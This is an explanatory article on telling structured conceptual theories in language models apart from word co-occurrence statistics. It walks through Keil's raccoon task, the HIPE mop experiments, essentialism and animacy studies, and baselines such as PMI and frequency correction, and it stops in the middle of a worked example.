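# Testing whether a language model has a theory or only word statistics

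## Why does a right answer not show that a model has a theory?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of writing to predict which piece of text comes next. Psychologists and computer scientists now give these models many questions first written for children, such as what makes an animal the kind of animal it is, or what a person with a mistaken belief will do. The models often answer correctly. A correct answer could reflect structured knowledge of animals or minds, or little more than which words tend to appear together in the training text. Researchers have developed experimental controls to tell the two apart.

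In a well-known task, the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a doctor who operates on a raccoon until it looks just like a skunk, then asked them what the animal was. In a retelling by JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, the animal ends up black with a white stripe and has implanted glands that make it smell like a skunk. Keil's kindergartners said it was a skunk and his fourth graders said it was a raccoon, according to *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology* (Johnson and Carey, 1998), which reused the task. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) puts the change at age seven or eight. Older children seem to believe that an animal's kind depends on something other than its looks, such as what its parents were.

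A language model that also answers "a raccoon" may have something like the older child's belief, or it may be repeating what people have written publicly about this famous story. A blog post, Cognition and Culture's *Essentialist animals?*, asks whether a raccoon altered to look and smell like a skunk would actually be a skunk, and answers in the next sentence that it would still be a raccoon. A program that had stored those two sentences could pass Keil's test without any knowledge of animals.

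(Even "right" needs some care here. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, gave adults stories about creatures that mutated into the likeness of another species but still had offspring of the original kind. Surprisingly few adults consistently held that the creature had kept its kind, and the answers shifted with the way the experimenters put the question. The "right" answer to the raccoon question is the one that older children usually give to Keil's story.)

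### What a model learns from text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a whole word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce this sum:

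loss = − Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

A position adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave the token one chance in a hundred. The formula has no term for raccoons, parents or surgery. *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at OpenAI proposed next-token prediction as a training strategy in 2018, when very few researchers believed it would yield anything resembling understanding. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason in writing.

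Why would predicting tokens teach a program anything about meaning? The usual starting point is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. The linguist J. R. Firth popularised the idea in the 1950s with the remark that "a word is characterized by the company it keeps". A toy example makes it concrete. Take a training text of six sentences:

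- The skunk has a white stripe.
- The skunk left a foul smell.
- A white stripe marks the skunk.
- The raccoon has a black mask.
- The raccoon raids bins at night.
- The skunk raids bins at night.

Now count co-occurrence, meaning how many sentences contain both an animal's name and some other word:

| Other word | With "skunk" | With "raccoon" |
|---|---|---|
| stripe | 2 | 0 |
| smell | 1 | 0 |
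| mask | 0 | 1 |
| bins | 1 | 1 |

Each column is a crude profile of a word. The cosine is a common measure of how similar two profiles are. For counts like these, it runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (same proportions). Here it is 1/(√6 × √2), or about 0.29, and all of that similarity comes from the bins. With billions of sentences instead of six, such profiles group animals with animals and tools with tools.

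The same table can also produce an answer to Keil's question. His story mentions a stripe and a smell. "Skunk" shares three sentences with those words and "raccoon" shares none, so a program that uses this tally answers "skunk", as a kindergartner would. If we add a seventh sentence to the text, "After the operation the raccoon is still a raccoon", then a program that completes "the animal is still a" by looking up what followed "still a" in the text will answer "raccoon", as a fourth grader would. Neither program contains any biology, and the answer depends on which count the program uses and which sentences are in the text.

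### What psychologists mean by a theory

A "theory" in this literature is more modest than a scientific theory. Johnson and Carey describe intuitive theories as the mental structures that determine what kinds of things a person thinks exist and that provide a causal understanding of them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a list of facts about dogs (they chase squirrels, lick faces and chew bones) with a theory of dogs, on which they are predators descended from wolves, which humans domesticated, and have their traits because of this history. Some psychologists and philosophers go further, holding that concepts themselves are organised within and around theories. *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out this view.

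What a theory lets its owner do matters more for testing. Gopnik and Wellman's *Reconstructing constructivism* lists wide-ranging predictions, inferences about what could have happened, and inferences about what would happen if someone intervened. The last kind distinguishes causes from mere correlates. *Causal Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines X as causally related to Y if and only if an intervention that changes X will change Y. Yellow, nicotine-stained fingers are correlated with lung cancer, so they help to predict it, but cleaning them does not reduce anyone's risk.

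This suggests a working criterion, which is that a model has a theory of a domain to the extent that it has structured knowledge from which correct predictions follow, both for new cases and for the effects of interventions. The criterion leaves aside whether the model is conscious. In the raccoon example, the model would need to give consistent answers to related questions, such as what the altered animal's young would be and what a skunk's kittens would become if they grew up among raccoons. A single belief about ancestry and kind answers both questions, and would answer them equally well for an animal nobody has written about.

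People can also have the facts without the theory. Johnson and Carey tested ten people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that often leaves vocabulary much stronger than general reasoning, and ten children matched to them for vocabulary. The two groups could name about the same number of animals (14.4 and 14.8 on average) and did about equally well at judging which animals breathe, have hearts and so on. But most of the participants with Williams syndrome said that surgery turns a raccoon into a skunk, while most of the children denied it. After being taught that dogs have an unfamiliar body part, only two of the ten participants with Williams syndrome concluded that people have it too, compared with seven of the ten children.

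One participant sorted living from non-living things correctly, which seems to require an adult concept of life. Yet 62 percent of her reasons were irrelevant or of the sort that preschoolers give, such as that a thing exists or is useful, compared with 9 percent among the matched children who had sorted equally well. When she talked about death, she never mentioned the body ceasing to work. Johnson and Carey concluded that she had almost certainly just learned, as an isolated fact, that people call plants and animals "alive". They found this by checking her answers across several tasks, since the sorting task alone could not have revealed it.

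### Three explanations of a right answer

For a language model that answers "a raccoon", there are broadly three candidates.

A model may answer correctly by reproducing a *memorised passage* from training text that contained the question and its answer, or something very close. If the tester changes the story in the question enough, that passage no longer supports the answer.

A model may answer correctly by relying on a *low-level regularity*, a pattern in the tokens that one can state without saying what any of the words mean, such as "in a story that ends by asking what the thing is now, give the name that came first". This is a bigger problem for an experimenter than memorisation, because the pattern also works on stories the model has never seen, whatever animals they involve. It fails only on stories where the first name is the wrong answer. If someone cuts up a tyre and stitches it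 into a pair of sandals, for example, the rule still gives "a tyre".

The model may instead have learned the *abstract pattern* that animals remain the same kind of thing when their appearance changes and pass that kind on to their young, while artifacts can become whatever someone makes them into. Ordinary writing contains plenty of evidence for this pattern, mostly in sentences that have nothing to do with Keil. If the pattern is rich enough to meet the working criterion, it is a theory.

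Early experiments often couldn't separate the three. *You are what you're for*, a 2023 study, gave GPT-3 and BLOOM transformation stories like Keil's. What a thing was for and what it was made of affected the models' answers more than what it looked like. The paper concludes that language alone may be enough to produce such beliefs about categories. That may well be so. But some of the test stories came from the published literature, so the models may have memorised them, and agreement with human answers does not by itself rule out a low-level regularity.

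Writing new problems partly addresses this. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote their own, such as choosing an unlikely object to replace a missing tool (a table tennis racket can be used to dig a hole). GPT-4o did as well as the human participants when prompted to reason in writing, while the older GPT-3.5 did worse. Memorized answers are a poor explanation for GPT-4o's performance. It could still have relied on a cruder link between the words for objects and the words for tasks, though that link would have to produce correct answers even for unlikely objects.

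Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty plain:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | theory) / P(answer | no theory)

Suppose a model with a theory would say "raccoon" 95 percent of the time, and so would a model that had merely stored the blog post. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the answer doesn't change the odds that the model has a theory. Now suppose that on a new kind of question, a model with the theory would be right 90 percent of the time and a model with only the stored passage would be right 50 percent of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 1.8, and ten in a row, if they are independent, multiply the odds by about 357. These numbers are invented, but they show why an experimenter looks for questions on which the rival explanations predict different results.

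### All three are statistical

The abstract pattern about animals and artifacts comes from the same next-token training as the rule about "still a". People often frame the issue as a choice between statistics and understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) described the debate of that time as partly about a contrast between mental models that rely on statistical correlations and mental models that rely on causal mechanisms. This contrast is a reasonable description of what a system ends up with, but it is misleading about where the system got it.

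Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call the mistake the "String Statistics Strawman" and lay it out in four steps. Language is a system that generates sentences from underlying structure. Language models, like the older Markov models, are statistical models trained on strings of words. Linguists have known since Noam Chomsky's 1957 work that surface statistics of strings cannot capture such a system. Therefore language models do not capture it. The last step is the mistake. A simple Markov model predicts each word from the few words before it, much like the "still a" program above, and can represent little else. A modern network can in principle represent far more than the surface of the strings it learned from. Futrell and Mahowald compare the inference to concluding that people, because they learn language from sound, can only represent patterns of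 sound.

A learner could turn "the raccoon is hungry" into a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same result on short sentences but differ on "the raccoon that is asleep is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces "is the raccoon that asleep is hungry?" In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained networks to form questions and found that they had learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure. So the training data alone did not determine which rule a network learned, and a critic who knows only that a network learned from strings can't say which one it has.

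Futrell and Mahowald treat whether a particular network has learned a particular structure as an empirical question, and they grant that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. Their argument concerns language, but the same question arises when the subject is animals or causes. Children's theories also draw on statistics. Gopnik and Wellman review experiments in which children infer causal structure from how often events go together. But children can also act on the world and see what happens, while a program learning from a fixed text can only read about other people doing so. We should expect any model to use some regularities, so the dispute is about which ones it uses.

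### Clever Hans and the logic of a control

The classic example of how to settle such a dispute is Clever Hans, a horse who became famous in Germany in the early 1900s because he seemed to do arithmetic. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him for sums and dates, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst worked out that Hans was watching the questioners, who unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it.

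The same method applies directly to language models. A researcher identifies the cue that might be producing the right answers, removes it without changing anything else, and checks whether the model still performs well. The hard part is removing only the cue. Blinders hide the cue from a horse, but they may also upset it. A questioner who doesn't know the answer is a cleaner control, because the horse still sees a person. Pfungst's critics have also pointed out that he never managed to make Hans answer wrongly on demand by giving him false cues, which would have shown the effect of supplying the cue as well as the effect of removing it.

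A language model may answer correctly by relying on cues in the wording, so experimenters change the wording and check whether the answers are still right. An early case involved false-belief stories, in which a character doesn't know that someone has moved an object. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 handled these stories about as well as nine-year-old children, a result that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses. Tomer Ullman then made small changes that removed the character's false belief, such as making a container transparent, and models made errors on the altered stories. This suggested that they had been matching the familiar plot, but the changes also required some physical reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis which found that many of the errors came from a poor grasp of the physical set-up, such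 as what a transparent bag lets a person see, and not from a failure to represent beliefs.

### What depends on the answer

All three explanations predict that a model will answer correctly on Keil's own story, but they predict different answers in cases its training text did not prepare it for. For example, a wildlife officer might find a raccoon that somebody has dyed black with a white stripe, describe it to a chatbot, and ask which diseases it might carry. A memorised passage about Keil would not help the model answer. A model that relies on which words tend to appear together may list the diseases of skunks. One that has learned what makes an animal the kind it is will list those of raccoons, and should also answer correctly about a dyed badger.

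*From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) argues that the networks behind today's language models often struggle to put familiar elements into statistically unusual relations, because they depend on the combinations in their training data. If that is right, a high score on ordinary questions will overstate how well a model handles unusual ones. The score is a much better guide if the model has the abstract pattern, at least where the pattern applies.

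## What does a theory predict that word associations do not?

An experimenter who wants to detect a theory has to start with a particular one, because a claim like "the model knows what a mop is" rules out almost nothing. A claim about what makes a mop work implies that some details of a story should change the model's answer and that others should hardly matter, however prominent they are.

The psychologists Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman published a claim of this sort in 2004. Their HIPE theory (history, intentions, physical structure and events) describes how people understand artifacts, the things people make for a purpose.

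### A causal graph for a mop

According to HIPE, people think about an artifact with the help of a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph has five parts:

- *Design history*: why somebody made the object, if anybody meant to make it at all.
- *Goal*: what the person using it wants to achieve.
- *Physical structure*: what the object consists of.
- *Action*: what the user does with it.
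- *Outcome*: what happens as a result.

Design history affects structure, since someone who sets out to make a mop will look for absorbent material. The goal affects the action. Structure and action together produce the outcome. History and goal are therefore distant causes, which influence the outcome only through structure and action.

This arrangement has a testable consequence called screening off. Once a reader knows what the object is like and what the user did with it, learning why somebody made it should add nothing:

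P(outcome | structure, action, history, goal) = P(outcome | structure, action)

Suppose that 95 percent of objects made for wiping up spills are absorbent, compared with 30 percent of objects that came about by accident. Suppose also that pressing an absorbent object on a spill works 90 percent of the time, and pressing any other object on it works 10 percent of the time. Someone who knows only whether an object was made for the job or came about by accident should expect success in 86 percent of cases for the deliberate object (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and 34 percent for the accidental one. Someone who also knows that the object is absorbent should expect 90 percent for both. An object's history is still correlated with success, but it doesn't improve the prediction once absorbency is known.

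A mere association between "made for wiping up spills" and "wiped up the spill" has no reason to switch off in this way.

Chaigneau and colleagues tested the prediction with short stories about an improvised mop, pencil and whistle. In the baseline mop story, Jane wants to wipe up a water spill, so she makes an object out of thick cloth and a long stick. Later John wants to wipe up a spill, finds the object and presses the cloth against the water. Four other versions each spoil one part of the graph. The last column of the table below shows how often each version contains the words "water spill".

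| Version | What changes in the mop story | "Water spill" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 5 |
| History | The cloth gets stuck to the stick by accident while Jane clears the attic | 3 |
| Goal | John is looking for food and picks the object up absent-mindedly | 3 |
| Structure | The object has plastic bags in place of the cloth | 5 |
| Action | John presses the bare end of the stick against the spill | 5 |

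HIPE predicts that the plastic bags would lower the success rating and that the history and goal changes would not, whereas a program that judged success by how much a story is about water spills would mark down only the history and goal versions.

The other objects follow the same scheme. The pencil is a lightly burned stick, and in the structure version somebody has polished it with sandpaper instead. The whistle, used to call a dog, is a seashell with a broken tip, and in the structure version resin plugs the hole. After each story, participants answered one of three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The causal question was whether John probably achieved the result, such as wiping up the spill. The function question was whether the story illustrated what a mop is for, and the naming question was whether "mop" was an appropriate name for the object.

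### How the models rated the stories

Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, gave these stories to OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-40B. All three models are now outdated (the version of GPT-4 dates from March 2023). Each model received the same instructions and warm-up examples as the human participants, then the baseline story, then the four altered versions in random order. The model's earlier answers stayed in its context throughout.

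The table gives the number of points that each change took off the average rating for the causal question, compared with the baseline story.

| What changed | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

GPT-4's ratings are very close to the human ones, but GPT-3's are not, because an accidental origin lowered them more than the wrong material did. Across all three questions, the rank correlation with human ratings (1 means both sets of scores are in the same order) was 0.92 for GPT-4, 0.74 for Falcon-40B and 0.67 for GPT-3.

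Musker and Pavlick had reason to think that GPT-3 could not use a seven-point scale properly, so they also asked for yes or no answers. GPT-3's correlation with people's answers rose to 0.81, while GPT-4's was 0.88 and Falcon's 0.62. Part of GPT-3's correlation is easy to achieve, because any model that prefers the unspoiled story to the spoiled ones will agree with people to some extent. HIPE predicts more specifically that structure should matter more than history, and action more than goal, for each of the three questions. That makes six comparisons, of which guessing would get three right on average. GPT-3 got five right with yes or no answers, four when the experimenters read the probability of "yes" directly instead of counting how often the model produced it, and three on the seven-point scale. Five other ways of presenting the stories to GPT-3 produced correlations of only 0.28 to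 0.5.

The naming question provides a further check, because people answer it differently from the other two. Changing the structure lowered their ratings for the name by 2.7 points, while changing the action lowered them by only 1.1. This makes sense because, as Musker and Pavlick point out, a bowl used as a spoon is still a bowl, but a flattened bowl may not be. GPT-4's ratings also fell more when the structure changed (2.5 points) than when the action did (1.7). GPT-3 gave similar answers to all three questions, and when it answered yes or no, the action affected the name more than the structure did.

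GPT-3 knew the relevant facts. In an earlier version of the study, *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, Musker and Pavlick (2023) asked it 15 simple questions about mops, pencils and whistles and counted 13 of the answers as fully correct. It answered, for instance, that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work. The people with Williams syndrome likewise knew facts about animals without having the theory.

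Screening off predicts that something will matter very little, so a model could pass the test by ignoring Jane and John's motives altogether. The second experiment therefore changes the history, the goal or both, while keeping the structure and action the same. People's ratings fell somewhat after either change and further after both, as did GPT-4's and, this time, GPT-3's. Falcon-40B had got every comparison right in the first experiment, both on the scale and with yes or no answers, but that success looks less impressive now because its ratings did not fall significantly when the history, the goal or both changed.

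(Strictly speaking, people shouldn't have lowered their ratings either, if the near causes screen off the distant ones completely. But the stories never describe the object completely. Cloth that got stuck to a stick by accident might well fall off again, and a reader who suspects this is using the history to fill in the structure, just as the graph would suggest.)

### What the mop stories leave open

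The design rules out crude association with the topic. It also varies one cause at a time, so most of the altered stories nearly form a minimal pair with the baseline, meaning two test items that differ only in what is being studied. The history versions are an exception because they rewrite several sentences. They also mistakenly say that John sees the object "that Jane had made" after it has come together by accident.

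Two other word-based accounts remain possible. Every story presents the details in the same order: history, structure, goal, action. A program that gave more weight to later details would find structure more important than history and action more important than goal, as HIPE predicts. It would also wrongly rank goal above structure, since the goal comes later in the story but matters less to people and to GPT-4. But if the program also registered that "thick cloth" appears near "mop" in ordinary writing more often than "plastic bags" does, it would reproduce much of the human pattern without any causal graph. Shuffling the order of the details would be an easy way to weaken this account. The pencil story is harder to explain by association, because one has to see that a burned stick leaves marks and a sanded one doesn't, though many people have written about drawing with charcoal.

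The stories have also been public since 2004, when Chaigneau and colleagues published their study, so GPT-4's training data may have included the stories and even the findings. GPT-3's training data may have included them too, but GPT-3 did badly, so exposure alone is evidently not enough to do well. Mops, pencils and whistles are also very familiar objects. One remedy, which a later section covers, is to replace the familiar word with an invented string and define it in the prompt.

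Three objects is a small sample, and one of the whistle items is faulty. In the action version, John whispers his dog's name into the shell instead of blowing into it. This is supposed to fail, but a dog may well come when it hears its name, and GPT-3 gave that answer. When Musker and Pavlick replaced the name with a random word, GPT-3 answered that the dog would not come.

Musker and Pavlick declined to conclude that GPT-4 processes word meanings as people do. Researchers have generally assumed that passing tests like HIPE's requires an understanding of objects grounded in the physical world. Musker and Pavlick argue that if a model that has learned mostly from text can pass, perhaps the tests never measured such grounding, in models or in people. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, takes a more favourable view, suggesting that the HIPE results could be read as revealing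 causal models inside GPT-4. It also discusses evidence that models develop coherent internal representations of space and time. Both positions seem reasonable on this evidence. The experiment does establish that GPT-4 had something GPT-3 lacked, and that this was not knowledge of facts about mops.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the HIPE experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4 already came close to the human ratings, so a slightly higher score on the same stories would add little. Tests with new objects and reordered stories would be more informative.

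### What makes a chicken a chicken

Essentialism, in psychology, is the belief that something deeper than appearance makes a thing the kind of thing it is. It predicts that a change in appearance matters less than a change in whatever is essential. *You are what you're for* also uses new stories, written to test this on GPT-3 and BLOOM. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but it doesn't produce eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. The question is whether it is a chicken or a worm.

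A change of purpose made GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to say the thing had become something new, while a change of appearance added only 11 points. In a second experiment, changing what the thing was made of added 46 points and changing its appearance added 26. In a third experiment, which varied everything at once, purpose outweighed material by 74 points for artifacts and 59 for living things, but by only 7 for things like clouds and soil. BLOOM's results were weaker and more mixed.

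Word association could explain these results unusually directly. The experimenters asked GPT-3 what each thing was for and used its most frequent answer, and they also got the descriptions of materials from GPT-3. "Produces eggs" was therefore a phrase that GPT-3 readily produced in response to "chicken". A model that merely chose the animal whose name went best with the description of its purpose would give the same answers. The experimenters respond that judging whether a thing survives a radical change is the classic test of essentialist belief, and that the stories favoured appearance by saying outright that the thing "looked like a chicken". The label does provide some safeguard, since a program that counted category names would tend to choose "chicken". But writers often say that something looked like a chicken when it wasn't one, so "looked like" may itself be a cue to discount the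 name.

Biology doesn't support the purpose rule very well either, since a cockerel is a chicken even though it never lays an egg. People do give weight to purpose in stories like these, so GPT-3's answers may still be human-like, but a belief about ancestry would also affect its answers to other stories. The study also tested a smaller version of GPT-3 on published stories about animals that grow up with another species. On two sets of these, the model agreed with the majority of people only 19 percent and 7 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent on Keil's transformation stories. When stories about upbringing also mentioned what the animals were for, agreement rose to about 70 percent. We would expect these results if the model had learned links between animals and their purposes but had not learned firmly that offspring are the same kind of animal as their parents.

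A cleaner comparison uses statements that are equally common knowledge but true for different reasons. Airplanes have both wings and passengers, but only wings seem to be part of what an airplane is. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) call properties like wings principled and properties like passengers statistical. They had 84 people rate 208 such statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the score for "Airplanes have wings" from 2.9 to 2.6, and the score for "Airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6.

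Some psychologists have argued that no learner could acquire the distinction between principled and statistical properties from associations, since nothing in the grammar of the sentences marks it. But principled properties tend to be more prevalent, so a learner that tracked only prevalence could partly separate the two. Hu and colleagues therefore controlled statistically for how likely people thought each thing was to have the property. For six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for "airplanes" and "have wings" were. This similarity distinguished principled from statistical properties, but the difference largely disappeared after they controlled for prevalence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the statements directly, as people had. After the same adjustment, GPT-3.5's ratings barely preserved the distinction, while GPT-4's preserved it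 clearly.

Hu and colleagues read this as proof in principle that a learner can induce sophisticated causal models from language. It does seem that a model can learn the distinction from text, which was supposed to be impossible, but "causal models" is a stronger claim than the ratings support. How common a feature is among airplanes can differ from how often people write about it, and definitions of an airplane mention wings far more often than passengers. A model that had learned which words appear in definitions could therefore make the same distinction. The change of method also makes it hard to say how much of the difference between the older and newer models is a difference in what they know. Despite its date, the study tested no model later than GPT-4.

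### The peanut in love

A third group of tests concerns animacy, whether a thing is alive and can feel or act on purpose. Ordinary sentences are of limited use here, because a model could learn that "shoe" rarely goes with "thought" without representing whether shoes are alive. Stories in which everyday objects behave like people can avoid this problem. In 2006 the psychologists Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum gave Dutch participants such stories, including one about a peanut that dances and sings about a girl he has just met. They recorded the N400, a brain response that is larger for words that fit the context poorly. After the peanut story, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut was salted".

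Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families on English translations of the stories. In place of the N400 they used surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gives to a word, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. In one story, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers and sing, and the test compares the surprisal of "foolish" and "valuable" as descriptions of the diamond. Without the story, words like "valuable" had lower surprisal in all the models. With the story, words like "foolish" had lower surprisal, and in the large models this happened for over 90 percent of the 60 stories.

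A reader who has accepted that this diamond is a character would respond in the same way, but so would a program that used only words such as "told", "liked" and "sing" and ignored the diamond. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, distinguish two versions of this rival account. Individual words and phrases in the story may raise the probability of related ones, as "smile" and "crazy about her" do for "in love". Or the event as a whole may do so, since people who sing about someone they have just met are often in love. On the original Dutch stories, two of the six language models they tested reproduced the full reversal. In the other four, the story removed the usual preference for words like "salted" but did not produce a clear preference for words like "in love". According to Hanna and colleagues, Michaelov and colleagues also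 built a simple model that ignores the object and still produces the effect. People may not need to picture a living peanut to show the effect either.

Hanna and colleagues tried to starve this explanation by cutting the story to a single verb. They made 10,000 fragments such as "The chair spoke and began to" and compared the model's predictions for the next word with its predictions after "The woman began to" and after "The chair began to". Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they come apart:

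D(A‖O) = Σ A(*w*) log [A(*w*) / O(*w*)]

Here A(*w*) is the probability of the next word *w* after the sentence about a person, and O(*w*) is its probability after the sentence about the talking object. In every model, adding the verb made the predictions for the object more like those for a person. For example, a cart that "noticed" was likely to be described as "angry". But the predictions sometimes still followed the object's usual associations. A dime that "retired" was likely to be described as "rare", and a telephone that "sighed" was predicted to begin to "ring".

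One verb is a much weaker cue than a whole story, but it may still be enough for word associations to produce a human continuation. Whoever speaks is usually a person, so "spoke and began to" would suggest a human action even without the chair. A better question would depend on both the object being a chair and its now being alive, such as whether a chair that can speak might object when someone sits on it. Neither "chair" nor "spoke" alone points to that answer.

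Later work has mostly tested more models without removing this difficulty. In *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Pucci and Zanzotto (2024) gave the stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several Llama 2 and Mistral models. Because they couldn't get probabilities from some of these models, they asked each one to rate its surprise from 0 to 30. The ratings followed the human trend, with objects that acted like people becoming less surprising as the story went on. But a rating could reflect what people generally find odd about a talking apple pie, so it is less direct evidence than a measured probability.

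There is less evidence for newer models, and it concerns only ordinary animacy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used 9,532 pairs of openings such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. A model passed a pair only if it favoured words for people after the first opening and words for things after the second, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B passed between 45 and 50 percent of the pairs, no better than the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. This criterion is harsh, because a model that generally favours words for people can fail even when the verb shifts its predictions in the right direction. The models are also very small by current standards, and Punzo and colleagues chose them so that they could trace the components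 responsible. The peanut stories do not seem to have been tried on the large models of 2025 and 2026.

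## How much can word statistics alone get right?

Word association could explain many of the results on mops, chickens and peanuts. To measure how much it could explain, researchers write a program that uses only word counts, give it the same test as the language model, and compare the scores. If the counting program gets 90 percent of the answers right, a language model's score of 92 percent is very weak evidence that the model has a theory.

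### Counting words and pairs of words

The crudest statistic is word frequency, or how often a word occurs. Researchers often measure it on the Zipf scale, where a word that occurs once in a million words scores 3 and each additional point means the word is ten times as frequent. A program that always picked the more frequent of two answers could do well on a badly built test without reading the question.

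A better rival looks at pairs of words. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))]

Suppose that in a collection of a million sentences, "stripe" occurs in 1,000, "skunk" in 500, and both in 50. If the two words occurred independently, we would expect to find both in only 0.5 sentences (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0005). The actual count is 100 times as high, so their PMI is log 100, or 4.6 in natural logarithms. "Raccoon" occurs in 2,000 sentences, four of which also contain "stripe". We would expect two by chance, so that PMI is only log 2, or 0.69. A program that uses PMI will therefore associate "stripe" more strongly with "skunk" than with "raccoon", even though "raccoon" is four times as common as "skunk".

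In 2003, Frank Keller and Mirella Lapata compared word-pair probabilities from a large web corpus with human judgments of plausibility. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), the rank correlation was 0.6 for frequent pairs and close to zero for infrequent ones. The low correlation for infrequent pairs makes sense, because a count near zero can't distinguish a sensible pair that people rarely write down from an absurd one. For example, a person could dig with a table tennis racket but not with a lullaby, yet both pairs would have counts near zero.

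*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) tests whether four simple baselines can tell plausible sentences from implausible ones (a teacher buying a laptop versus a laptop buying a teacher, for example). Whenever people rated the plausible sentence higher, at least one of the four baselines did too. Four random guesses would include a right answer 15 times out of 16, so this result alone is only weak evidence that the baselines can detect plausibility. But more of them tended to be right on the pairs where people saw the biggest difference in plausibility. So the pairs that look best in a benchmark, with one obviously sensible sentence and one obviously silly one, are also the easiest for word statistics.

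### Correcting for the answer's own frequency

Language models have a frequency problem of their own. A common word is a fairly likely continuation of almost anything, so it can beat a rarer word that fits the question much better. The usual correction subtracts the log-probability that the answer has after a neutral prompt:

corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

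Suppose the question is "It has a striped face and digs tunnels. The animal is a", and the neutral prompt is just "The animal is a". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Answer | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| badger | 0.10 | 0.002 | 3.91 |

"Dog" has a higher uncorrected probability than "badger". But the clues made "dog" slightly less likely and "badger" fifty times more likely, so "badger" has the higher corrected score.

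The correction can go too far. If the same clues raised the probability of "aardwolf" from one in a million to one in 5,000, its corrected score would be 5.3, higher than the score for "badger", even though the model assigns "aardwolf" a probability 500 times lower. The result also depends on which neutral prompt the experimenter chooses.

A deeper limitation is that the corrected score has the same form as PMI, which can also be written as log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y*). The correction therefore removes the effect of how common the answer is, but leaves in any association between the answer and the words of the question. For example, "striped" and "badger" may just be words that often appear together.

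### Two contexts and two targets

Choosing the test items differently removes the frequency problem without any neutral prompt. In a crossed minimal pair, the experimenter writes two contexts and two targets, such that each target is right after one context and wrong after the other. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, used sentences like these: "Because cats are carnivores, people love them. Families would feed cats with" and "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with". The targets are "fish" and "cabbages". Here are some invented log-probabilities:

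| Context | fish | cabbages |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are carnivores | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| If cats were vegetarians | −3.5 | −4.5 |

Each number is the sum of four parts:

score = average + context term + target term + interaction

The average is −3.5. The context term, which is how much a context raises or lowers both foods alike, is +0.5 for the carnivores and −0.5 for the vegetarians. The target term, which is how likely a food is regardless of context, is +1.25 for fish and −1.25 for cabbages. The interaction is what remains, +0.75 where the food suits the diet and −0.75 where it doesn't.

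To isolate the interaction, take the advantage of fish over cabbages after the first context and subtract its advantage after the second:

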